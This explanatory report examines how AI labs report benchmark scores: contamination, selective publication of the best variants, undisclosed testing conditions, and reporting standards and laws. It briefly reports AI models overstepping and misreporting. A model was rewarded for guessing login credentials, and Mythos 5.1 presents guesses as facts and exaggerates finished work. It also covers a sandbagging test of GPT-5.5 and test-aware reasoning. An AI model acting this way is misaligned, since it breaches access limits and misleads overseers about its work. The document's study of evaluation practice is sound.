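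Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing code, even when it can't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even with random rewards. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace this increase to clipping, which limits how far each training step can change the model and can strengthen habits it already has. But the switch to code can't explain the whole gain from random rewards, because if both accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code every time would have added only 11.5 points, about half of that gain.

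Wu and colleagues offer contamination as the main explanation. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none. They then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training on wrong rewards activated memorized answers in Qwen models, though less strongly in the newer Qwen3-8B. This did not happen in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

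*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that leaked questions can't explain every case. The experiment used newly generated math problems and two saved copies of OLMo 2 7B. One was from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, early in "mid-training", a stage that uses more selective, task-focused data. Both copies trained on the same written answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of answers.

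With answers written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. In its best run, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the averages better reflect what random rewards usually do. Wu and colleagues still have strong evidence of memorization in Qwen on MATH-500, but Mao and colleagues show that random rewards can also bring out an ability that doesn't depend on leaked questions.

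These experiments show why a researcher who reports a 29-point gain from reinforcement learning shouldn't imply that the whole gain came from mathematics the rewards taught the model. They used small models and a few hundred training steps, so they don't show that random rewards would do much for a leading model. A second run with random rewards serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, and takes little compute for a model of this size.

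### What labs disclose about practice tasks

Launch tables generally compare finished models, and labs seem to rarely, if ever, publish how much of a gain came from pretraining and how much from post-training. The summary table in Anthropic's September 2026 card has no scores for models before post-training, so readers can't tell which stage of training produced Claude Fable 5.1's 27.9-point lead over Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The card's description of training doesn't list the post-training tasks either.

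Anthropic discloses more about its alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. It says that, unless marked otherwise, none of them use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training. A similar statement beside each capability score would be very useful. The closest example of one is Anthropic's correction about the ARC-AGI puzzles it used in training Claude Opus 4.5.

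Labs can find this information when they need it. After Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use training environments had rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, it audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the affected ones from future runs. A similar audit could also record which environments resemble OSWorld 2.0.

Smaller research projects show what fuller disclosure could look like. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The search covered close paraphrases as well as exact copies.

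But a search for copied test questions doesn't measure how much a model was trained on similar tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that an audit of about 6 million training and validation examples found no exact duplicates of its test questions, but acknowledges that some of the training tasks require the same multi-step reasoning as BBH, one of its benchmarks. The earlier Flan project went further and removed 44 tasks related to MMLU from its fine-tuning data.

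Some training items fall between copying and practice. *Soft Contamination* examines items that repeat a benchmark question in different words, and how they can also help a model with the benchmark's other questions. For each headline benchmark, labs could report:

- how many post-training tasks share its format or closely resemble it;
- how much of the post-training they made up;
- whether the lab used the benchmark, or its public practice set, to choose training data;
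- whether the new model shares its predecessor's pretrained model.

### Cost, interaction and fair practice

The two extra combinations in the worked example each need a full post-training run. That is expensive even for a leading lab, especially now that labs spend so much on reinforcement learning, so it would be unreasonable to require it for every release. But stating whether two releases share a pretrained model costs nothing. Labs can also test the pretrained models with a few solved examples in the prompt, or try the four combinations on smaller models and label the result as an estimate.

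Labs can also publish the pretrained model's pass@k, which is inexpensive. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally did better after it. A high pass@k also suggests that the model could already sometimes solve many of the tasks, and that post-training may mainly have made it more consistent.

The stages of training depend on each other, so no division of the gain can be exact. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities may depend on the starting model. Mao and colleagues took two OLMo copies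 that both scored 3.5% and trained them with correct rewards. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The second copy's earlier training had given it an advantage that didn't show in its score until after reinforcement learning.

Publishing a range partly answers this objection, because the gap between 12 and 17 points is the interaction. But the old post-training method was probably tuned for the old pretrained model. If it works poorly on the new one, the 58% in the table is too low, and the upper estimate of 17 points for post-training is too high. A lab should therefore say whether it adjusted the old method for the new model.

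A lab should also say where it considers pretraining to end and post-training to begin. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, mid-training on 5 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 3,896 billion OLMo had already been trained on, raised the model's accuracy from 2.5% to 13.5%. If one report counts mid-training as pretraining and another counts it as post-training, they could attribute much of the same gain to different stages.

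Some developers may object that practice is a legitimate source of skill and needs no special disclosure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that it is legitimate. They compare it to high-altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. A model that practices repairing bugs may well get better at it, which is what many customers want.

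That is a good argument for allowing practice, but not for failing to disclose it. A customer whose work closely resembles the benchmark can rely on the practiced model's score, and Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are is still useful for this purpose. A company that plans to train a model further for its own unusual tasks would learn more from comparing models that have all had the same practice.

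## What to do with results that contradict the headline score

A launch table covers only some of the tests a lab has run. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for that model and others. The summary table in the system card covers 13. Few people would read a table with 212 rows, and many of the tests probably overlap, but readers can't tell whether the results left out agree with the ones shown.

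A result can contradict the headline in four ways, and each calls for a different disclosure:

| Contrary result | Possible explanations | What the lab should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Other benchmarks of the same skill show a smaller gain, or a loss | Narrow practice, different scoring, chance | Those results, near the headline score |
| Other variants or runs of the model scored lower | Chance, or a variant tuned for one test | How many the lab tried, the range of scores, and the released version's score on a fresh run |
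| Internal tests or staff judgments disagree | The benchmark misses something that users notice, or the staff are wrong | Both findings, and why the lab trusts one more |
| A later outside test comes out lower | A different model version, budget or set of questions | An update that accounts for the gap |

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a lab trains 10 variants of a model, each with a true score of 70% on some benchmark. Chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the lab can expect its best variant to score about 73.1%. If it publishes only that score, it has reported a real measurement that is probably about 3.1 points too high.

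| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Real variants differ in quality, and picking the best one is a sensible way to develop a model. If the variants' true scores and the random error in measuring them both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of 10 will score about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck. The lab can remove the luck by testing the winner again and publishing only the second result. If the winner did well because it happened to suit the tasks in the first test, the second test needs new tasks.

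Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. Suppose a lab compares a new model with an equally good old one on 20 benchmarks, again with 2 points of noise in every score. The new model should score higher on about 10 of them, by an average of 2.3 points. A table of those 10 benchmarks would show an improvement in every row, although the new model is no better.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

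Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of the answers from two anonymous models. A statistical method converts the votes into points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many private variants on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

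How much this practice raised scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so these figures can't both describe the same set-up. The leaderboard's operators replied in Arena's *Our response* that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

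Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard as a test. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the highest of several noisy scores takes advantage of this noise.

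The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 22 points too high. That is twice Arena's figure and far below 100, but larger than the gap that put the identical copies four places apart. The error would shrink as votes accumulated.

Arena argues that votes cast after release soon remove the bias. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This helps, but if Arena counts 2,000 fresh votes together with 2,000 from before the release, about half the bias remains. Counting only the fresh votes would remove it.

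The two sides also disagree about access. Arena points out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, capacity permitting. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score permanently, but Arena publishes results only for publicly available models. Even without an agreement between them, a lab can state in its own announcement that it tested 27 variants and give the range of their scores.

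### The Llama 4 that Meta didn't release

The model Meta entered on the leaderboard really was better at winning votes than the one people could download, so more votes would not have solved the problem.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch announcement reported a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" (reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025). The leaderboard's operators then said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of this version's contests, which showed longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

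When the operators added the version Meta had released, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that the version on the leaderboard was optimized for chat. The article adds that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta therefore disclosed something, but it left out the score of the released model, which a developer deciding whether to use Llama 4 would have needed most.

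Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta's AI division, so he isn't a neutral source, but his account is consistent with the leaderboard entry. A lab that uses several variants in one table should name the variant in each row.

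### o3 on FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI then tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
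|---|---|---|
| Tester | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | A preview of o3 | The released o3 |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Budget and harness | Not disclosed | Python, and apparently up to 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

According to *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* by ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. OpenAI also said that the released model could not use as much computing per task.

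Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more compute or different problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could not tell which. Epoch's own token budget was small, and in November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to 1 million, because models kept reaching the old limit. The April result may therefore have understated what o3 could do with more tokens.

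The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, and o3 solved the same 45 and none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%. At least five points of the drop would then have to come from something else, such as the model, the budget, the harness or chance.

OpenAI's announcement had included a second, much lower score for o3, at or below 10%, but outsiders couldn't tell why the two scores differed. Labeling each score with its inference budget and number of attempts would have prevented much of the later confusion. When OpenAI released o3, it could also have run the released model on the December problems with the December settings. Any remaining difference in score would then have come from the model or from chance.

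The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only on the day it announced o3. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

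In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quotes an apology from Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, who added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether the company had trained on the problems even indirectly.

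None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and neither does the lower score in April, given how much else had changed. But a company can benefit from seeing the solutions without training on them, for example by using them to choose between two versions of a model. OpenAI should have disclosed its access next to the score. The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check, but a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so the check could detect only a large advantage.

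Neither result can be compared with current scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Contrary results that Anthropic published

Anthropic's September 2026 system card compares Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on eight programming benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 55.8% | +13.8 points |
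| FrontierSWE v2 (scored from 0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.57 | +0.09 |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | 70.5% | 73.4% | +2.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 86.6% | 89.1% | +2.5 points |
| ProgramBench | 86.3% | 87.6% | +1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 81.2% | +1.2 points |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 54.1% | 54.7% | +0.6 points |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.9% | 63.6% | −1.3 points |

If Anthropic had published only the first row, readers would have expected a model that was much better at programming. The median change is about 2 points, counting the 0.09 change on FrontierSWE as 9 points.

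The FrontierCode scores are from each model's best setting, which was medium effort for Fable 5.1 and the second-highest level for Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead at low and medium effort but behind at every higher level, where its unrequested edits lowered its score. An instruction to be brief reduced those edits, but Anthropic kept the score from the official set-up. Fable 5.1's weaker results at higher effort are more useful to a customer than most of the gains, because they suggest running it at medium effort, where it also costs about half as much per task as Fable 5.

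FrontierCode isn't in the card's summary table. The omission doesn't look like an attempt to hide a bad result, since the table also leaves out FrontierSWE, CursorBench and ProgramBench, on which Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5. It does include HealthBench Professional, a medical test on which the score fell from 63.3% to 62.1%. Still, many people read only the summary, and a footnote to the table about FrontierCode would have reached them.

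Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The advance looks much smaller on the index than on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the score rose from 24.7% to 52.6%. A broad index is harder to cherry-pick than a single benchmark, but this one would be more convincing if Anthropic listed the 46 results behind the Mythos 5.1 figure.

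Staff who used the model found faults that the benchmark table doesn't capture. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 often presents guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how much of a job it has finished, and ignores important instructions. It sometimes keeps repeating an action that isn't working. Anthropic gives no examples or counts, so a reader can't tell how frequent these faults are.

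This account comes from the part of the card where Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers, so weaknesses support that conclusion. Signs of unexpected strength would count against it, and the card includes some. METR found the model markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a contest in training a small language model quickly, although it thought Anthropic might have trained its models for similar tasks. METR rated Mythos 5.1 below expert level on two tests that need more judgment.

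Anthropic also published an internal test result that conflicted with its staff's judgment. In CoBench, a model has to find the causes of real faults that Anthropic's engineers solved, using a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, but staff thought it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic reported both findings in the card and suggested that Mythos 5.1 may run shorter investigations on the same token budget. It also stated that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, so readers know what result would count against its conclusion.

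### Benchmarks that outsiders can't check

Nobody outside Anthropic can run CoBench, because it consists of the company's own records. Labs cite other internal benchmarks in launch announcements as evidence of progress. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI programming test on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the benchmark's contents or how it checked the tasks. In the Claude Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic compares the model only with its previous one on an internal test of autonomous programming.

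Readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain on Expert-SWE is more than chance variation unless they know the number of tasks and runs. If the benchmark has 100 tasks and OpenAI ran each model once, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, treating the two scores as independent. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 2 points.

Internal benchmark questions are less likely to leak onto the web, and they can cover work that public tests miss. But a lab can tune its training to its own tests, and if it has 30 of them, it can publish whichever score improved most. If the lab leaves that test out of its next announcement, no one outside will notice.

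Ganhotra argues that internal benchmarks should come with the same audit trail as public ones. At a minimum, a lab should report the number and type of tasks, the grading method, the date it finalized the task list, and whether it used the scores to guide training. It should also test at least one competitor's public model and publish a few sample tasks. An outside evaluator could inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Without these details, an internal score is weak evidence, and a lab shouldn't use it as its headline score.

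### Deciding what to report before seeing the scores

Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't quietly replace it with a more flattering one. A lab could do the same for a model launch:

1. Before testing the final version, write down the benchmarks, their versions, the harness, the budget, the counting rules and the models for comparison. Start from the list used for the previous release.
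2. Publish every result on the list, including losses and tests that failed to run.
3. Give a reason for dropping any benchmark from the previous list, as Anthropic did when it left out MMMU-Pro.
4. State in advance what result would change the conclusion.
5. Report any serious disagreement among the staff who used or tested the model, along with the lab's reason for its final judgment.

The lab can keep the plan private until launch. It could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

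For the eight programming benchmarks in Anthropic's card, a plan might have read: "We will describe Fable 5.1 as a better programmer than Fable 5 if it scores higher on at least seven." Fable 5.1 would have just passed. If the two models were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, Fable 5.1 would win seven or more only 3.5% of the time. Programming benchmarks overlap, so the true chance is higher. The plan would also have had to specify the effort level in advance. At maximum effort, the standard setting in Anthropic's summary table, the loss on FrontierCode would still have counted as one loss out of eight.

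A lab could still add tests after seeing the results, as long as it labels them as unplanned. These tests often reveal something important.

### Noise, confidentiality and volume

Noisy internal results are still worth publishing, because noise is what makes selective reporting misleading. Labs could object that publishing every result would bury readers in meaningless declines, but readers can cope with a few if they know to expect them. Suppose a new model is truly 3 points better than the old one on each of 20 benchmarks, with 2 points of noise in every score. About three benchmarks will still show a decline. The chance that none will is only about 4%, so a long table without a single decline should make a reader more suspicious.

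Confidentiality is a stronger objection. An internal test may contain customers' code, and a list of variants may reveal unannounced products. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, discusses a similar problem with evidence about the dangers of AI. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, but accepts that limited staff time and companies' trade secrets make full openness impossible. For instance, METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

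A lab can withhold the tasks and still publish the outcomes. "Two internal programming tests showed a decline of 1 to 3 points" reveals very little about the tasks. If that is still too sensitive, an outside evaluator can compare the public results with the private ones and report whether the public ones are representative. METR already had scores on 212 benchmarks, so it could probably have added a sentence on this with little extra work, although Anthropic had asked it to assess research ability, not to audit the launch table.

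The rule covers only planned tests of the version that the lab releases, because labs test models constantly during training and would otherwise have too many internal results to report. For all other tests, a count is enough: "We also ran 14 unplanned programming tests on the final model, and it did worse than its predecessor on four."

Under this limit, a lab could still test an almost finished version, see where it does well, and then register a favorable list for the final one. Starting from the previous release's list makes this harder, since the lab has to explain each benchmark it drops. But the lab could still add benchmarks it already knows the model will do well on, so it should also report whether anyone had seen an earlier version's scores before it fixed the list.

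## What reporting standards ask for, what labs disclose and what may be withheld

Several groups have written standards for reporting parts of the information described so far. Some standards apply to a model, some to a single score, and some to an audit, which is a formal evaluation of an AI system. A complete document about a model can still omit how the lab ran any particular test.

### Five standards compared

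Model cards are the oldest of these standards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents describing a trained model's intended uses, its data, and how well it works for different groups of people. The system cards that labs now publish developed from model cards and are far longer, but each lab still decides what to report about each test.

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting results on benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that someone could misuse. They had first consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Most of the criteria are familiar, such as the model version, the number of questions and the active safeguards. The last group is less common and covers what result would have changed the lab's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the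 results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. Because STREAM covers only reporting, a report can meet every criterion even if the test it describes is bad.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people who run a test. It recommends that reports state who the auditors were, who chose and paid them, and what access they had to the model. A lab can include this information in its system card instead of publishing a separate document.

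OpenAI ends its playbook for outside evaluators by listing six items that future standards should require. Angulo and colleagues designed a form with only four fields, which a reporter fills in once for each score. For each of their five types of contamination, the reporter enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".

The form comes with a program that flags weak entries, including one in the designers' own sample record. That entry lists the risk of the model finding answers during the test as "controlled", because the evaluator had switched off the network and reviewed the transcripts. But the form's rules make the correct entry "unknown", because nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment.

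| Standard | Attaches to | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2019) | A model | Intended uses, data, metrics, results for different groups | Harness, inference budget, contamination |
| STREAM (August 2025) | A benchmark result in a model report | Relevance to a threat; test construction and grading; elicitation; model performance; human or other baseline; interpretation | Contamination; subjects other than chemistry and biology |
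| Audit Cards (2025) | An audit | Auditors' identity, scope, methods, access and resources, integrity, review; also justifications, assumptions and limitations | Details specific to benchmarks, which it leaves to other guidance |
| OpenAI's list (May 2026) | An outside evaluator's report | Claim, test content, tested system, budget, elicitation methods, validity checks | Error bars, training data |
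| The form by Angulo and colleagues (2026) | One score | Results for subgroups of tasks, harness and budget, contamination controls, whether others can generate new test items | Cheating the grader; error bars, which it leaves to STREAM |

These standards work better together than separately. A lab reporting a programming score could use OpenAI's list to describe the system, STREAM for the statistics and the four-field form for contamination. Even then, nothing would explicitly require the lab to report how many private variants it had tested or how much of a gain came from post-training.

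OpenAI's list is the only one of the five that names sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for it by setting up a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead to retraining that removed the ability. GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. A report with only the scores would have omitted the main reason to be cautious about them.

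### What reports contain in practice

Three audits have measured how much of this information appears in published documents. All of them have serious limits.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged the reporting independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the results.

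STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternative criteria, such as those for human and automatic graders, are counted as one. For each of 16 of the 23, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion. No report met the other seven, which include providing a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would overturn the lab's conclusion.

Each report did much worse than this composite. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23, and Google met at most 5 of 19.

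Some of the missing details affect what a reader would conclude about risk. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models find problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no improvement. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so this was hardly negligence, but a warning that the easier format might have reached its ceiling would have helped readers.

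Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test than the model did. Still, readers can judge danger better from an imperfect human baseline than from a comparison with older Gemini models.

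All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so the results measure how far the three reports were from the researchers' own ideal. The reports came out in early 2025, before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. They were among the most detailed of their time.

Angulo and colleagues audited a wider range of documents. Two outside coders examined 41 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports, 38 of which counted toward the results. To avoid picking favorable examples, the coders assessed only the first capability score in the body of each document.

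Five of the 38 documents (13%) fully reported the harness and budget, though 92% mentioned at least something about them. The 13% may overstate disclosure, because a document could count as fully reporting if it named its harness, the version and the number of attempts, without giving a token limit. No document addressed all five types of contamination, and only two fully addressed direct contamination.

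Benchmark papers reported budgets more often than system cards did, by 21 percentage points, although the researchers had predicted the reverse. Since no type of document scored above 21%, the rate for the 12 system cards must have been about zero. Some labs may still report budgets, because a card could describe its Terminal-Bench budget carefully, as Anthropic did in April, and get no credit if another benchmark came first.

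The two coders often disagreed. Their agreement on each item ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When one coder rated five documents again, agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.84. On harness and budget, the two coders gave the same rating to only 48% of the documents, and a member of the research team settled the disputes. The exact figure of 13% is therefore uncertain. The broader finding, that most documents mention the set-up but few describe it fully, is easier to trust, because much of the disagreement was over whether to rate a description "partly" or "fully".

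The third audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), rates 12 well-known benchmark papers on five items, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The audit began when two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not tell from the reports and the benchmark's code which score to cite.

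The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported inference cost in any form or identified its test environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of running the same one. Several named a Docker image (a packaged copy of the environment), but only by a label that its owner can later attach to a different image.

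A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass, and some of the scores are debatable. The original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it tested models with a plain prompt. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that "not applicable" would also have been reasonable, which would have raised the paper's total by a quarter. The comparison between the two groups is also uneven, since questions about tools and environments barely apply to a static test. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't directly measure what labs disclose at a launch.

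Despite these weaknesses, the three audits found the same gap using different documents and methods. Reports usually name the benchmark but rarely explain how the evaluator ran the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

### What the law requires

Almost everything in the five standards is voluntary. The new laws on advanced AI deal mainly with catastrophic or "systemic" risks, so they cover tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, but not the programming and mathematics scores that labs typically publish when they launch a model.

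The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and to keep a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results for the regulator. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random runs would include no cheating 59% of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

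The public sees much less. Under the Code, companies publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The Act's separate summary of training data is public, but it contains no test results.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act doesn't require the summaries to state the harness, token limit or number of attempts, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

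New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required large developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the governor, the agreed version requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

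Official guidance focuses more on ordinary benchmarks, but it is voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced a first best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan.

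A lab can therefore comply with all these laws and still announce a score on SWE-bench Pro without saying how it ran the test.

### What a lab may withhold, and what it can offer instead

Labs have three good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation private. Published questions can end up in training data, some test material could help people do harm, and some details would help competitors. Each reason justifies withholding only certain information, and labs can publish a substitute for most of it.

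A lab worried about leaked questions can keep them private and still publish the design and at least one example. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. According to Reed and colleagues, readers couldn't tell whether the set tested the ability to retrieve facts or to plan. Publishing one question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, would have settled this while keeping the other 32 secret.

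For some benchmarks, the evaluator can also publish the program that generates the questions. Others can then create new questions, so a leak of the old set matters less. This works better for arithmetic problems than for questions that experts must write by hand, such as those in virology.

Per-task results don't reveal the questions, but they can reveal the correct answers to someone who already has the questions. Suppose a private test has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and its owner tells labs which of their answers were right. A lab that submits A for every question, then B, then C, will know all 200 correct answers after three rounds. If the owner releases only total scores, the lab learns only how many of the correct answers are A, B, C or D.

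A test owner can prevent this by listing the results under scrambled task numbers and limiting how often each lab can submit. If the owner uses the same scrambled numbers for every model, outsiders can still compare two models task by task. Full transcripts need more protection because they often contain both the question and a correct solution. The owner could share them only with researchers who agree not to repost them or use them for training.

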